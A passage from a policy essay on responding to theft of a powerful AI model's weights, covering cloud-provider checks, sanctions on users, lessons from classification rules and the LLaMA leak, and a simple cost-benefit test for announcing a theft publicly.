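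A broader search soon becomes intrusive. Suppose cloud companies ran an identification test on 100,000 models, and it wrongly flagged one in 10,000. They would have to investigate ten innocent customers to find one real copy, if there was one. The search would also expose private work, and European law forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what customers store. Gekker and colleagues' experts also want wider use of hardware that protects weights from theft by hiding data from the machine's owner during processing, but this hardware would prevent a cloud company from seeing what a customer runs.

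A narrower duty on cloud companies is more promising. They could verify the identity of customers who rent enough chips to run a large model, check files against official checksums, and test a customer's model when the government gives them a reason to suspect it. They would need these procedures in place before any theft. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a government order of June 2026 that required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch the models off worldwide. The order was effective only because the models ran on systems that Anthropic controlled. Khawam argues that export controls can still help after weights become public, but only at the right chokepoints, and rented computing power is an obvious candidate.

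### Sanctions on users

Sanctions work best against companies that sell a service built on Model M, because they need banks, customers and cloud contracts. Their service also has to answer queries from anyone who pays, so an investigator can buy access and run a fingerprint test on the model. Intelligence agencies and terrorist groups, the users who worry people most, can ignore the threat of sanctions.

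The government would also have to prove where the model came from. A company accused of using stolen weights might reply that it had only trained its own model on Model M's answers, which may break a contract but is not theft of the weights. A test that shows only a connection between the two models can't prove which of these happened.

The dispute over Chinese open-weight models shows how quickly sanctions can spread to people who did nothing wrong. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that American officials have suggested they might restrict such models in retaliation for alleged copying of this kind. According to Lawfare, the Treasury secretary said that sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. A rule about Model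 M could avoid most of this harm by naming the stolen model and punishing only people who knowingly host, sell or run it. Anyone who downloaded it innocently should have time to delete it without penalty.

### When secrecy still makes sense

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets a useful test for American state secrets. An agency may reclassify information that officials have properly released only if it can reasonably recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it. The agency head must also decide, document by document, that reclassification will prevent significant and demonstrable damage.

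eCFR's *Classified National Security Information* (2010) explains what counts as recoverable. The agency must know most of the people who hold the information, be able to contact them, and expect no wider spread. If the information was online, officials consider how often people accessed it and whether anyone copied or publicised it.

This test applies only to deliberate releases. Leaked secrets don't lose their protection automatically, because otherwise a thief could declassify a document by publishing it. When documents reach the public archives by mistake, officials also ask whether removing the information from public view would significantly reduce the harm. That question fits stolen weights better. Even if nobody ever recovers a thief's copy of Model M, keeping the model from a second thief can prevent a great deal of harm.

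| Situation | Can the developer find the holders? | Does secrecy still help? | Sensible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner kept a copy it should have deleted | Yes | Yes | Recover or delete the copy, with signed confirmation |
| One unknown thief may have a copy | No | Yes | Protect the other copies; tell the government and selected defenders |
| Criminals are selling copies | Perhaps a few | Somewhat | Add checks by cloud companies and wider warnings |
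| Anyone can download the weights | No | Hardly at all | Stop hardening for this model; help every defender |

In about a week, LLaMA went from approved researchers, whom Meta could contact, to the situation in the last row of the table. A developer that learns of a stray copy at a partner should therefore make its calls that day. Takedown requests can draw attention to a leak. GitHub published Meta's notice, including the repository's address, and Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that the chief executive of Hugging Face shared news of another of Meta's requests.

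### Should the public be told?

A public announcement reaches defenders whom nobody thought to warn, and it lets outside researchers look for copies. It also tells every criminal that Model M is dangerous and that its developer may still be guarding it badly. Let *p* be the chance that someone already has a copy, *B* the harm that an announcement would prevent in that case, after subtracting the harm from alerting the thief, and *A* the harm from attracting new thieves. An announcement is worthwhile if

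*pB* > *A*.

At a leak rate of 2% a month, *p* is 5.8% in month 3, so *B* would have to be more than 17 times *A*. By month 9, *p* is 16.5%, so *B* would only have to be about six times *A*, and *A* is smaller because the last site has reached SL3. Nobody can measure *A* or *B* precisely, but the comparison favours telling the government at once, selected defenders within weeks, and the public normally only after the remaining copies are secure.

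Delay can do harm, because *B* shrinks as open-weight models catch up and misuse may begin before anyone outside the selected group is ready. Developers would also welcome a reason to keep embarrassing news quiet. The government should therefore decide whether to delay, and any delay should end after a fixed period unless officials renew it. Once a theft is confirmed, *p* is 1, and an announcement is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. If the weights are already on a public website, *A* is close to zero because nobody needs to break in to get them, and the government should publish whatever helps defenders without helping attackers.
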